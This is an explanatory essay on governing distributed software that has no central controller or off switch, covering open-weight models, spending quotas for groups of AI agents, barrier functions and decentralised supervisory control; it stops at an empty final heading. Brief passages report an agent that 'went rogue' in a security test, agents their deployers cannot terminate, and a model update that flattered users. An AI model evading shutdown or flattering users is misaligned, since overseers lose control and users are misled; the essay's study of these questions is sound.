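# Governing software that has no central controller or off switch

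## Controllers, off switches and what it means to govern software

Governing software means keeping it within set limits, knowing what it is doing, and being able to stop it. For most software, an operator does this. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can receive a legal order about it. A bank can cap the sums that its payment program transfers, read the program's logs and shut it down, and a court can order the bank to do any of this. Other software runs on many machines under many owners, and no single person or component can direct all of it. Public blockchains, the rival trading programs in a stock market, some networks of hijacked computers and some networks of AI agents are like this to varying degrees. Some of this software also changes its own structure as it runs, so the programs an inspector examines one day may not be the ones running the next.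 It is not obvious whether anyone can limit, monitor or stop such software.

The question has become pressing because of AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as web browsers and payment accounts, with little supervision. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models released since then often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some developers now run agents on infrastructure designed to resist outside interference, a practice examined in *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026). Lawmakers have begun to propose compulsory kill switches, or ways to halt a system quickly. A US bill of July 2026 would require developers of the most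 powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). It came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

### Many parts, many owners, and no one in command

Most software that has no central controller or off switch is a distributed system, which *A brief introduction to distributed systems* (van Steen and Tanenbaum, 2016) defines as "a collection of autonomous computing elements" that looks to its users like one coherent system. Each element, or node, is a machine or a running program that can act by itself. Nodes cooperate by exchanging messages. Each node keeps its own clock, so the system has no common time, and in an open group any newcomer may join. Some nodes can fail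 while the rest keep running. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport joked that in a distributed system, the failure of a machine you had never heard of can make your own useless.

None of this rules out a central controller, a single component or organisation that can see the whole system and command every part. Van Steen and Tanenbaum's textbook *Distributed Systems* (2023) gives the example of Google Mail, which had close to 2 billion users in 2022 and handled some 10,000 messages a second. Google spreads that load over many computers but controls them all. Akamai had more than 400,000 servers in the same year, holding copies of other firms' websites close to the people who visit them, and it runs all of those servers. Thousands of AI agents under one company also have a central controller. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains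 its models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research and closely monitors their behaviour once it deploys them internally. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced Control Room, a tool to track and stop AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

A system can have many owners and still have one party who controls every part, at least for some purposes. Millions of people, for example, own phones that one manufacturer can update overnight. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguished three questions about decentralization in a 2017 essay, *What Does Decentralization Really Mean?*, which the Foundation for Economic Education republished. He asked how many computers make up a system, how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers, and whether the system behaves as one object or as a swarm whose halves would both keep working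 if separated. A blockchain, a ledger that its participants keep and check jointly, has many computers and many controllers but one agreed record. The file-sharing network BitTorrent also has many of both, but it has no agreed record.

Counting owners can also mislead. Buterin imagines a blockchain whose participants buy most of their hardware from one firm, and someone who bribes or coerces that firm into adding a hidden way to shut the hardware down. One party could then halt most of the machines, even though they would still have thousands of owners.

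Governance depends most on whether anyone can give an order that takes effect across the whole system. Hu and Rong ask, "who can decisively intervene when something must stop, change, or be ended?" They call this capacity override power, and they distinguish its absence from autonomy. An agent on a rented cloud server may act alone for days, yet the cloud company can end it at any moment. A simple program that follows fixed rules may be impossible to end if nobody can override the infrastructure it runs on. Even a single, known deployer may lack override power, since Hu and Rong describe AI agents that their own deployers cannot terminate after launch.

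Engineers disagree about how often a system needs to do without a controller. Arellanes (2020), in *Self-Organizing Software Models for the Internet of Things*, argues that centralised approaches do not scale to the billions of connected devices now in use. Van Steen and Tanenbaum call it a stubborn misconception that centralised designs cannot scale. Their counterexample is the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, which has a single logical root but runs it on 13 root servers, each a large cluster of machines. They add that a central design is often better because a single point of failure is easier to manage and to harden. The size of the systems that single companies now run supports their view, at least where one organisation owns all the machines.

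Van Steen and Tanenbaum argue that distrust, administrative boundaries or geography more often force a system to decentralize. The participants in a blockchain do not trust one another enough to let any one of them keep the ledger. Buterin counts the lack of a sensitive central point as a defence against attackers, but it also hinders a regulator who wants to stop the system.

Published AI models are the plainest example of software losing its controller. The developer of an open-weight model puts its trained parameters online, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two models from the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.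 OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but copies already on other people's machines keep working.

Those copies do not exchange messages or appear as one system, so they are not a distributed system by van Steen and Tanenbaum's definition. Each owner can switch off their own copy, but nobody has a channel that reaches all of them.

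### Software that changes its own structure

Self-reorganising software adds, removes, replaces or reconnects its own parts, or rewrites their code, while it is running. It may or may not have a controller. Arellanes distinguishes self-adaptive software, in which a managing component typically monitors and changes the rest, from self-organising software, in which the parts rearrange themselves by following shared rules and none controls the others.

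Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, built a managed team of AI agents. A monitoring program scores each agent on six signs of overload, such as the length of its queue, its error rate and the variety of work it receives. When the score stays above a threshold for three checks in a row, the program proposes splitting the agent into two specialists and tests the new arrangement in the background before adopting it. A coordinator then takes over the old agent's name and address, so nothing changes for other programs, and an overseer who watches only that address would still count one agent. No person orders the split, but the operator installed the monitor and can remove it.

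Other designs go further and let the system change itself. The team in *MANTA* (2026) rearranges its lines of communication when the current structure is clearly failing. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, covers teams that create, modify or remove their own members, some with a central coordinator and some without. Another survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), describes a "hyperagent", a single program that can rewrite both how it does a task and how it improves itself.

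### Three abilities that can come apart

A company that hosts an AI model can limit it, watch it and stop it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the host's specific powers: monitoring use, capping the rate of requests, detecting anomalies, investigating abuse, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Limiting, watching and stopping are separate abilities, and other systems can offer one without the others. This is easy to overlook because hosted software offers all three together.

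The developer of an open-weight model, for instance, has a weak power to set limits, but only before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which such filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about biological risks. They also warn that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. After release, the developer can neither recall the copies nor observe them directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial substitutes for observation, such as fingerprints that let investigators trace a modified copy to its source, and clues from the misuse of similar hosted models. These help reveal kinds of misuse, but they do not let the developer observe use directly, as a host can.

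A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, has nearly the opposite combination of properties. It runs exactly as written, so a spending cap will hold if it was coded correctly. On a public blockchain, anyone can inspect what the program has done. But Hu and Rong explain that no single party can halt it unless the author built in a way to do so.

People can also stop software without knowing what it does. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose running code even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The owner can still cut the power. But Hu and Rong point out that someone who hosts such a computation cannot tell what it is, so the owner cannot judge whether cutting the power would prevent harm or cause it. The program may also resume on someone else's machine.

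### Twenty purchasing agents

A small invented case helps to make the remaining terms exact. Twenty AI agents buy supplies for twenty different owners. The owners have agreed that their agents may together commit at most 1,000 units of money, where committing money means placing an order that the buyer must pay for. No owner can command another owner's agent, and nobody keeps a running total. If *c*₁ stands for the amount that the first agent has committed, *c*₂ for the second agent's amount, and so on, the agreement requires that

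*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₂₀ ≤ 1,000.

A cap of 1,000 on the total that twenty agents commit is a global limit, which means it must hold for the system as a whole. No agent can check it from its own records. A local rule is one that a single part of the system can check and follow using only the information it has. If all twenty agents follow the local rule "Never commit more than 50", the total cannot pass 20 × 50 = 1,000. "Stop buying when the group reaches 1,000" is not a local rule, because an agent would need to know the other nineteen amounts to apply it.

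The safety boundary is the set of states that the system must never leave, together with the rules that keep it inside. Here, a state is a list of twenty amounts, and the boundary includes every list that totals 1,000 or less. A real boundary would usually combine several conditions, such as a spending cap and a ban on buying certain chemicals.

Keeping the agents within the limit means preventing the order that would take the total past 1,000, because once an agent places it, somebody owes the money. Suppose the total is 980 and two agents receive this figure at the same moment. Each commits 20, which would be allowed if the other did nothing, and the total reaches 1,020 even though both agents acted on accurate information.

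Knowing what the agents are doing requires at least knowing how much they have committed in total at a given moment. An auditor who asks them one after another may not get that figure, because the first agent can place a new order before the twentieth has replied. If one agent has split itself in two since the last audit, the auditor must also find out that there are now twenty-one agents.

Stopping a group of agents means halting every agent and leaving the group in a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing harm. Being switched off is not always a safe state. Suppose an agent has reserved 30 units of the same component from each of two suppliers and is due to cancel the slower supplier's order before a deadline. If someone cuts the agent's power before it cancels, 60 units remain committed instead of 30, and no program is running to cancel the spare order. A safe stop is a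 controlled halt that ends in a safe state. In this example, the agent would cancel the spare order before shutting down. This takes longer than a kill switch should, and it works only if the agent is still functioning well enough to carry it out.

A halt order must also reach machines that belong to twenty different people, and any agent it misses can go on buying. How much more that agent can buy depends on the limits already in place. Under the rule of 50 each, an agent that had committed 35 units before the order went out could add at most 15 more. Without such a rule, a single missed agent could spend the rest of the 1,000 and then exceed that total.

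## Dividing a shared limit into rules each part can follow alone

The quota of 50 each keeps the twenty purchasing agents within their shared cap of 1,000 without any messages between them. The quotas need not be equal. If agent *i* may commit at most *q*ᵢ, and *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*₂₀ ≤ 1,000, then the total committed cannot exceed 1,000. This holds even when the network is down and no agent knows what the others are doing.

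However, fixed quotas can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose one agent needs a component that costs 80 while the other nineteen have nothing to buy. The purchase would leave 920 of the 1,000 units unspent, but it exceeds the agent's quota. The owners could raise every quota to 80, but then the group could spend 1,600, which is over the shared limit.

### Moving quota from one agent to another

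The blocked agent can buy its component if another agent gives up 30 units of quota. One quota falls from 50 to 20, the other rises from 50 to 80, and the sum is still 1,000. Only these two agents have to communicate. The giver must lower its quota before the buyer raises its own. Otherwise, the quotas add up to 1,030 for a while, and the group could overspend.

*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) describes a method for databases spread over several sites. Its central rule is that one site must lower its limit before another raises its own, with the order reversed when the shared limit is a minimum. In the paper's example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. Each base starts with its own minimum of 50, so it can send away 30 aircraft without consulting the other. A base that wants to lower its minimum must first ask the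 other to raise its own by the same amount, then wait for confirmation. If the confirmation never arrives, some aircraft stay on the ground needlessly, but the total cannot fall below 100. The other base can also refuse or ignore the request without endangering the total.

In the demarcation protocol, a message that arrives twice is more dangerous than one that never arrives. Each message gives only the size of a change, so an agent that processed "raise your quota by 30" twice would gain 60 units when the giver had given up only 30. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a shared counter that avoids this problem. The counter builds on escrow, an older database technique that treats the distance between a number and its limit as a stock of rights to change it. A counter that starts at 40 and must not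 fall below 10 comes with 30 rights, which the copies of the database divide among themselves. Each copy keeps running totals of the rights it has created, passed on to each other copy and used, and these totals never go down. When two copies compare records, they keep the larger figure for each entry, so reading the same message again changes nothing.

A copy works out what it may still use from four of these totals:

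rights left = rights created + rights received − rights passed on − rights used.

In one example, a copy has created 30 rights, passed 10 to each of two others and used 5, which leaves it 5. Each copy records what it uses and passes on, so those figures are always current and no central server has to keep the accounts. A copy may not yet have a record of rights that another copy has sent it. It can therefore underestimate what it has left, which makes it too cautious, but it can never overestimate it.

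Transfers help less as the group nears its limit. Suppose the twenty agents have committed 920 units and each has 4 units of quota left. An agent that needs 80 must collect everything the other nineteen have, and it fails if one of them is offline. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina also warn that one transaction may use up the quota that another has just obtained, and that sites may flood each other with requests that can't be met. They suggest reserving the quota for whoever asked for it and making sites wait before they try again.

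### Payments with an unknown outcome

AI agents spend through outside services and often pass parts of their budgets to helper agents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a budget for two payments can then produce three. A coordinator allots one payment each to workers A and B, and B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but never receives a reply. The coordinator's software eventually declares A dead and takes back its unused payment. B spends that one too, and then A's original request goes through. The sums were right at every stage, but the coordinator had treated the missing reply as proof that nothing had happened. Zhu and Wang cite an earlier study that documented 63 budget overruns in working systems.

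Their remedy is to keep charging the budget for any payment whose outcome is unknown. Every unit is always in one of six categories:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

A unit of the budget goes into quarantine when an agent sends a payment request. It becomes available again only if authenticated evidence shows that the payment did not happen, never merely because time has passed. If no such evidence appears, the system can write the unit off permanently. Some of the budget may therefore go unused, as it does when the air bases lose a message.

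Zhu and Wang prove that this design keeps spending within the budget through crashes, repeated messages and network failures. They also checked it with automated tools and by deliberately crashing two test processes, but did not try it in a working business. The proof holds even if the AI agents are dishonest or incompetent, as long as every payment passes through a gateway that checks permits, and the gateway and the stored records are trustworthy.

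### When parts can act without consulting each other

Without quotas, two agents can exceed the cap even though both act on accurate information, as when two orders for 20 took the total from 980 to 1,020. Giving each agent its own copy of a shared spending record would not prevent this, because each copy would show exactly 1,000 after its own agent's order, and the excess would appear only when the agents combined the copies.

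In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014), Bailis, Fekete and colleagues worked out when this kind of failure can happen. They call a condition that must always hold, such as the spending cap, an invariant. Suppose two copies of the record start from the same valid state and change separately, each staying valid by itself. If merging them always produces a valid state, whatever the copies did, the permitted actions have a property called invariant confluence. In symbols, if the two copies reach states *D*₁ and *D*₂, their merger *D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂ must be valid.

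Bailis and colleagues prove that parts can safely act without consulting each other if and only if this property holds. Each part can then check an action against its own copy and go ahead at once. Without the property, no design can keep the invariant, let every part act without waiting, and still bring all the copies into agreement afterwards. For example, if two agents have lost contact and each has an order that fits its own copy, neither can tell whether the other has already ordered. If both go ahead, they may break the cap, and if either waits, it is no longer acting independently.

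The answer depends on the action as well as the invariant. The table applies some of the database results to the purchasing agents.

| Condition that must hold | What the agents do | Can they act separately? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total commitments stay at or below 1,000 | Place orders | No | Two orders may each fit alone but not together |
| Total commitments stay at or below 1,000 | Cancel orders | Yes | Cancelling only lowers the total |
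| No order goes to a supplier on a fixed list | Place orders | Yes | Merging valid copies cannot add a forbidden order |
| Every order number is different | Choose any number | No | Two agents may choose the same one |
| Every order number is different | Choose from their own reserved range | Yes | The ranges do not overlap |
| Order numbers run in sequence without gaps | Place orders | No | Each agent must know the last number used |
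| At least one agent stays on duty | Go off duty | No | The last two may leave at the same moment |

Many everyday conditions pass the test. Bailis and colleagues examined a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesaler's ordering system and found that ten of its twelve conditions needed no coordination. The other two required order numbers to run in sequence. A cap on total spending also fails the test, and it is the sort of limit people are most likely to want for a group of agents.

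Quotas avoid the problem by replacing the cap with a stricter condition. "No agent commits more than 50" passes the test because each agent's total changes only when that agent acts. But it also rules out states that the owners would have accepted, such as one agent at 80 and the rest at zero. Agents can make some of those states possible again by transferring quota, which requires a few messages.

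### What coordination costs

The agents could instead agree on every order before anyone places it, but this takes time because messages must travel between them. Bailis and colleagues calculated from measured network delays that servers in Virginia and Oregon could agree on about 12 transactions a second if each transaction had to wait for the one before. Servers at eight sites around the world could manage slightly more than 2. The measurements are more than a decade old, but the speed of light limits any improvement. That pace is too slow for a busy bank but easily fast enough for twenty purchasing agents.

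A split in the network is harder to handle. Suppose the group has committed 800 of its 1,000 units when a broken link separates twelve agents from the other eight. Each side sees 200 units left, and if both spend them, the total reaches 1,200. The agents could all stop buying until someone repairs the link. They could also agree in advance that only the larger side may continue, but this would leave eight owners unable to buy anything until the repair.

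With quotas, both sides can keep operating. If the twelve agents hold 120 units of unspent quota and the eight hold 80, each side can spend what it holds, and agents on the same side can still trade quota. Zhu and Wang prove that the units have to be divided beforehand. An unassigned unit cannot remain spendable on both sides of a split, because neither side can tell whether the other has used it.

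### Limits on quantities that change continuously

An order changes the total in one jump. The distance between two drones changes continuously, and so do the speed of a car and the load on a power line. Control engineers often keep such quantities within limits by means of a control barrier function. This is a function *h* that assigns a number to every state *x* of the system, chosen so that *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 in the safe states and *h*(*x*) < 0 in all others. For two drones that must stay at least a distance *d* apart, *h* can be the square of their actual distance minus *d*². The controller then has to satisfy

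d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes over time. On the right, *α* is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and grows as *h* grows. The condition therefore lets *h* fall quickly well inside the safe region, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. A system that starts in the safe region and always meets this condition stays there. Engineers usually add a filter that replaces each command another program proposes with the nearest command that meets the condition.

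The same idea works for the purchasing agents if they spend continuously. Let *h* be 1,000 minus the total committed, and let *α*(*h*) be 0.1 × *h* per hour. When the group has committed 800, it may spend at most 20 units an hour, and at 980 it may spend at most 2. No agent can check this limit alone, because it depends on the total. But the group will stay within it if each agent keeps its own spending rate at or below 0.1 × (50 − its own commitments), which is the continuous form of the quota of 50. The twenty local limits add up to 0.1 × (1,000 − the total), which is the group's limit.

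Engineers call a constraint that involves several agents at once a coupled constraint. They can often split it by giving each agent a share of the requirement, chosen so that the global condition holds when every agent meets its own share. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some coupled constraints do not split into pieces that each agent can check from its own information, and that the method fails if any agent does not keep to its share.

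Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues make the shares more flexible in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026). They give each vehicle in a platoon a number that is zero when the vehicle is safe and grows as it moves further outside its limits. Each vehicle must normally lower its number at every step, but an allowance can let it do so by less, or even let the number rise. The allowances of all the vehicles must add up to zero or less, so a vehicle can have extra room only if others give it up. A car can therefore drive too close to its neighbour for a moment if this helps the platoon recover.

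Ohnemus and colleagues simulated platoons of 5 and 40 vehicles in which two cars started out touching the car ahead and every car's controller commanded twice the permitted acceleration. Both platoons returned to safe spacing. The team also drove four miniature race cars, one of which joined the back of the platoon at high speed. Distances and speeds briefly went outside their limits, then recovered. In this test, however, the team used centralised solvers and switched off the procedure for deciding whether a new car may join. The experiment therefore supports the recovery rule, but it does not show that real cars could do the calculations among themselves fast enough. A guarantee of recovery is also weaker than a guarantee that the limit will never be crossed. It may be good enough for a following distance with some margin built in, but not for a payment that nobody can reverse.

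Finding a suitable *h* by hand is difficult when there are many machines. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, trained neural networks to supply both the barrier function and the steering commands, using only what each drone can observe nearby. The networks treat a situation and a rotated copy of it as the same, so they have less to learn. The researchers trained them on 8 simulated drones and tested them on swarms of up to 512 without further training. In the tests, 98.8% of drones avoided every collision in a swarm of 64, and about 90% did in a swarm of 512, compared with 78% for the best competing method at that size.

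This still means about fifty of the 512 drones hit something. All the swarms flew in a space of the same size, so the largest was 64 times as crowded as the smallest, and the results do not show whether the number of drones or the crowding caused the collisions. Hand-designed barrier functions caused no collisions with 8 or 16 drones, but with more drones the calculations became too heavy for the simulation. For large groups, the choice is currently often between a guarantee that takes too long to compute and a learned rule that usually works.

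### When some agents do not follow the rules

Robots share pavements with pedestrians, and automated cars share roads with human drivers. Nobody can count on these people to obey a local rule. Peng and colleagues designed their method for this situation, so that the controllable agents make up for the behaviour of the rest.

Each controllable agent estimates the positions of all the others, partly from its own observations and partly from what its neighbours report. It uses these estimates to calculate its own version of *h*, then subtracts a margin that it keeps adjusting. Peng and colleagues prove that the result is always below the true value of *h*. If even one controllable agent keeps its result at zero or above, the true *h* must be above zero, and the system is safe. As with the copies of the shared counter, errors in an agent's information can only make it more cautious than it needs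 to be.

Peng and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of four robots, one of them uncontrollable. Another robot had to stay within a set distance of the uncontrollable one without hitting it or any of three obstacles, while the remaining two travelled together to a target. All the robots stayed within their limits, but the test was small. The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state, that the controllable agents form a connected network, and that at least one of them can observe each uncontrollable agent. It also assumes that there is some bound on how strongly any agent can act, though nobody needs to know what it is.

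The method is also hard to use for spending because it assumes that every controllable agent knows the current value of *h*. This is reasonable for collisions, since a sensor can measure the distance to another robot. But for the purchasing agents, *h* is 1,000 minus the group's total spending, and no agent knows that total.

Even with that knowledge, the obedient agents could only partly compensate for the others. Suppose three of the twenty agents ignore their quotas. The other seventeen can commit at most 850, which leaves 150, but nothing prevents the three from spending more. If the seventeen learn in time that the three have committed 400, they can cut their own quotas to 35 each and keep the total at or below 995, as long as the three spend no more. If the seventeen have already committed 700, the total is 1,100, and changing the quotas won't reduce it because an agent cannot take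 back money that another agent has spent.

### What local rules require

All of these methods need a limit stated in measurable terms. Bailis and colleagues warn that their analysis protects only the conditions people write down, so a system can satisfy an incomplete list and still do what its owners wanted to prevent. For example, a cap on orders does little to limit spending if an agent can sign a contract with an open-ended price. Zhu and Wang require a maximum charge for every action before it begins, because a scheme that checks spending only between actions can let a single action exceed the budget before anyone knows its cost.

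Some limits have no unit to divide. A rule against misleading suppliers may be a good rule for each agent, but there is no total amount of deception to share out as quotas. Other limits are easy to state but hard to divide without also banning harmless actions. Suppose two chemicals are harmless separately but dangerous together, and the owners want the group never to hold both. Two agents could break this limit by each buying one. The simplest local rule that prevents this bans one of the chemicals for everyone, including owners who have a good use for it alone.

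The methods also need enough of the parts to follow the rules. With quotas, every agent must stay within its own, because a single agent that overspends can use up more than all the others have left. The demarcation protocol allows a site to refuse a transfer but not to exceed its own limit. Balegas and colleagues allow for machines that crash, but not for machines that misreport the rights they hold.

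Owners who do not trust each other's agents can have someone else enforce the quotas. In the example, each owner's bank could refuse any payment that would take that owner's agent past 50. The twenty owners could use twenty different banks, and no bank would need to know the group's total. When one owner transfers quota to another, the giver's bank would have to lower the giver's limit before the receiver's bank raised the receiver's.

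## Controlling and monitoring a system that no part sees whole

Separate banks can enforce separate quotas because each bank sees every payment that counts towards its own customer's limit. Other rules depend on events in several places, each monitored by a different program. The program that could prevent a forbidden step may then lack the information needed to identify it as forbidden. Control theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name decentralised supervisory control.

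### Supervisors with partial views

The theory describes a system by its possible sequences of events, such as orders, deliveries and payments. A supervisor is a program that observes some of these events and can block some of them, though not necessarily the same ones. It cannot make an event happen. In the standard arrangement, a single supervisor can stop an event, and does so only if it knows that the event is forbidden. Ricker and Rudie (2000), in *Know Means No*, define a supervisor as knowing this if the event would be forbidden after every sequence of past events that matches what the supervisor has observed.

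In a simple example, a van can pick up chemical A at a north dock and chemical B at a south dock, in either order. Each dock has a supervisor that sees only its own loading, and either supervisor can stop the van from leaving. If the van must not leave without B, the south supervisor can block departure until B is aboard. The north supervisor cannot tell whether B is aboard, so it never blocks departure, which does no harm because the south supervisor can. Ricker and Rudie analyse a system with the same structure, in which the supervisors make the right decision in all ten possible histories without exchanging messages.

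This works because the rule satisfies a condition called coobservability. For every forbidden step that could happen, at least one supervisor must be able both to block it and to know for certain that it is forbidden. In symbols, let *K* be the set of permitted histories and let *P*ᵢ(*s*) be the part of a history *s* that supervisor *i* observes. If an event *e* is possible but forbidden after *s*, then some supervisor *i* that can block *e* must meet this requirement:

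no history *s*′ with *P*ᵢ(*s*′) = *P*ᵢ(*s*) has *s*′*e* in *K*.

In other words, that supervisor cannot mistake what has happened for a history after which the step would be permitted. No supervisor has to know that a permitted step is permitted. Ricker and Rudie first tried a stricter condition, under which at least one supervisor had to know, for each event, whether it was permitted. They found that this condition ruled out systems that the supervisors could control.

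The rule must also be controllable, meaning that no unblockable event can turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. If the van could roll away by itself, supervisors at the docks couldn't enforce the rule, however much they knew. Supervisors that enforce a rule exactly, preventing everything forbidden and nothing else, exist if and only if the rule is both controllable and coobservable.

### When no supervisor can be sure

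Now let the chemicals be dangerous together, so that the van may leave with either one but not with both.

| Aboard the van | May it leave? | North supervisor has seen | South supervisor has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| A only | Yes | A | Nothing |
| B only | Yes | Nothing | B |
| A and B | No | A | B |

When the van holds both chemicals, the north supervisor's observations are exactly the same as if the van held only A, and the south supervisor's observations don't rule out that it holds only B. Each supervisor can stop the van, but neither has enough information to tell that it should, so the rule is not coobservable and the van leaves with a dangerous load.

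The north supervisor can fix this with one message. If it reports that A is aboard, the south supervisor can block departure as soon as it sees B. The message can come at any time before the van is ready to leave. In a similar example, Ricker and Rudie point out that a supervisor that asks for help only after it has seen a certain event reveals, by asking, that the event has happened.

Changing the default would also work here. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) describes the opposite arrangement, called disjunctive, in which an event needs permission from at least one supervisor. Each dock can give permission while it has loaded nothing, because the van then holds at most one chemical. Once both docks have loaded, neither gives permission and the van stays.

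The default affects what happens when a supervisor fails. If events go ahead unless someone objects, a crashed supervisor lets everything past. If events need permission, a crashed supervisor permits nothing, but a faulty one that permits everything overrides all the others.

Some rules cannot be enforced under either default unless the supervisors communicate. Suppose the chemicals are two halves of one product, so the van may leave empty or with both, but never with just one. If the van may leave unless someone objects, it can leave with only A, because the north supervisor cannot rule out that B is also aboard and the south supervisor cannot rule out that the van is empty. If the van needs permission to leave, it never gets it when carrying both chemicals, because each supervisor sees only one of them.

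Messages can also come too late. Suppose a van with both chemicals may leave only if A went in first. Once both are aboard, the supervisors can't determine the order even by pooling everything they have seen. Ricker and Rudie show that asking earlier may not help either. If the north supervisor asks about B as it loads A, and the answer is that B is aboard, B may have gone in before A or while the question was on its way. Reliable timestamps would show the order, but the parts of a distributed system keep separate clocks. The docks could instead agree to load one at a time, but they would then have to wait for each other.

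*Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) works out which extra events each supervisor needs to receive from the others, then computes the supervisors so that their joint behaviour is coobservable by construction. Its example is a blocked road tunnel, where supervisors at junctions with no visible problem must still close the streets that lead to it. *Decentralized Supervisory Control with Communicating Supervisors Based on Top-Down Coordination Control* (Komenda and Masopust, 2014) puts supervisors into groups and lets them communicate through a coordinator for each group. Supervisors then don't have to receive messages from every other supervisor, but the design reintroduces a small centre that can fail or be attacked.

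### The cost of checking a rule

A computer can quickly check coobservability for a small system with two supervisors. Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, give a method that takes time polynomial in the number of states. It tracks the real history alongside two alternatives, each of which looks the same as the real history to a different supervisor. The rule fails the check if a next step can be forbidden after the real history but permitted after the alternative history for every supervisor able to block it.

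The method tracks four states at once. It uses one for each of the two innocent histories and two for the real history, which it traces through a model of what is permitted and a model of what is possible. If each model has ten states, the method has at most 10⁴ combinations to examine. With twenty supervisors, it would track 22 states at once and have up to 10²² combinations to examine.

A cleverer method is unlikely to remove this growth. In *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control*, Rohloff and Lafortune (2003) report that the check is PSPACE-complete when the number of supervisors has no fixed bound. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists generally regard them as intractable. Even a method that is polynomial in the number of states may be hopeless for the whole group, because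 twenty agents with ten states each can be in 10²⁰ combinations.

Building the supervisors can be harder than showing that they exist. Rudie and Willems note that no polynomial-time method can build them in general, even when they are known to exist.

Delays add to the work, because a supervisor must then be certain using out-of-date information. An earlier method for checking rules under delay tested every combination of delays separately. With five supervisors, each up to three events behind, that makes 4⁵ = 1,024 tests. *A New Approach for Verification of Delay Coobservability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs only four tests for each event that the supervisors can block. The method is polynomial in the number of states, the number of events and the length of the delays, but still exponential in the number of supervisors.

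### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. As the table shows, decidable and undecidable versions can differ only slightly. All the questions in the table concern systems with a finite number of states.

| Question | One supervisor or observer | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Can supervisors enforce a given behaviour exactly? | Decidable | Decidable |
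| Can they guarantee a minimum behaviour and prevent anything outside a permitted maximum, if the system may get stuck? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Can they keep the system within permitted behaviour and always leave it able to finish its task? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Can observers who pool their complete records always tell permitted histories from forbidden ones? | Decidable | Undecidable |
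| Can observers who share what they see always detect a hidden fault within a fixed number of steps? | Decidable | Undecidable |

Rohloff and Lafortune describe two proofs that the control problem is undecidable. One shows that a method for solving it could also determine whether any given computer program eventually halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The other uses Post's correspondence problem, which asks whether someone can line up tiles from a given set, each with one word on its top half and another on its bottom half, so that both halves spell the same text. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved the result about pooled records and used it to show that a related control problem is undecidable. Thistle (2005), in *Undecidability in decentralized supervision*, also treats the control problem. The result about hidden faults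 comes from Sengupta and Tripakis (2002), in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable*.

Pooling complete records makes it harder to predict whether the observers will have enough information. Two histories of any length can leave each observer with the same record and differ only in how the events interleaved, and no algorithm can always determine whether such a pair exists. Tripakis shows in *Decentralized Observation Problems* that the question becomes decidable if the observers send only a yes or a no and a simple "and" or "or" combines their votes. But such votes can distinguish fewer histories than full records can.

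Tripakis also gives a case in which observers can monitor a system only if their memory has no fixed limit. Events *a* and *b* alternate for a while, then extra *b*s may follow, and the observers must report whether there were any. One observer counts the *a*s, the other counts the *b*s, and they compare totals. The counts can grow without limit, so no fixed amount of memory is enough.

Particular systems can still be analysed despite undecidability, and designers can often avoid it by accepting a stricter rule. Cai and colleagues define a stronger form of coobservability for which an algorithm always finds the least restrictive solution. Supervisors that satisfy it never give conflicting orders. However, the algorithm may find nothing permissible even when workable supervisors exist.

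### Coordinating without messages

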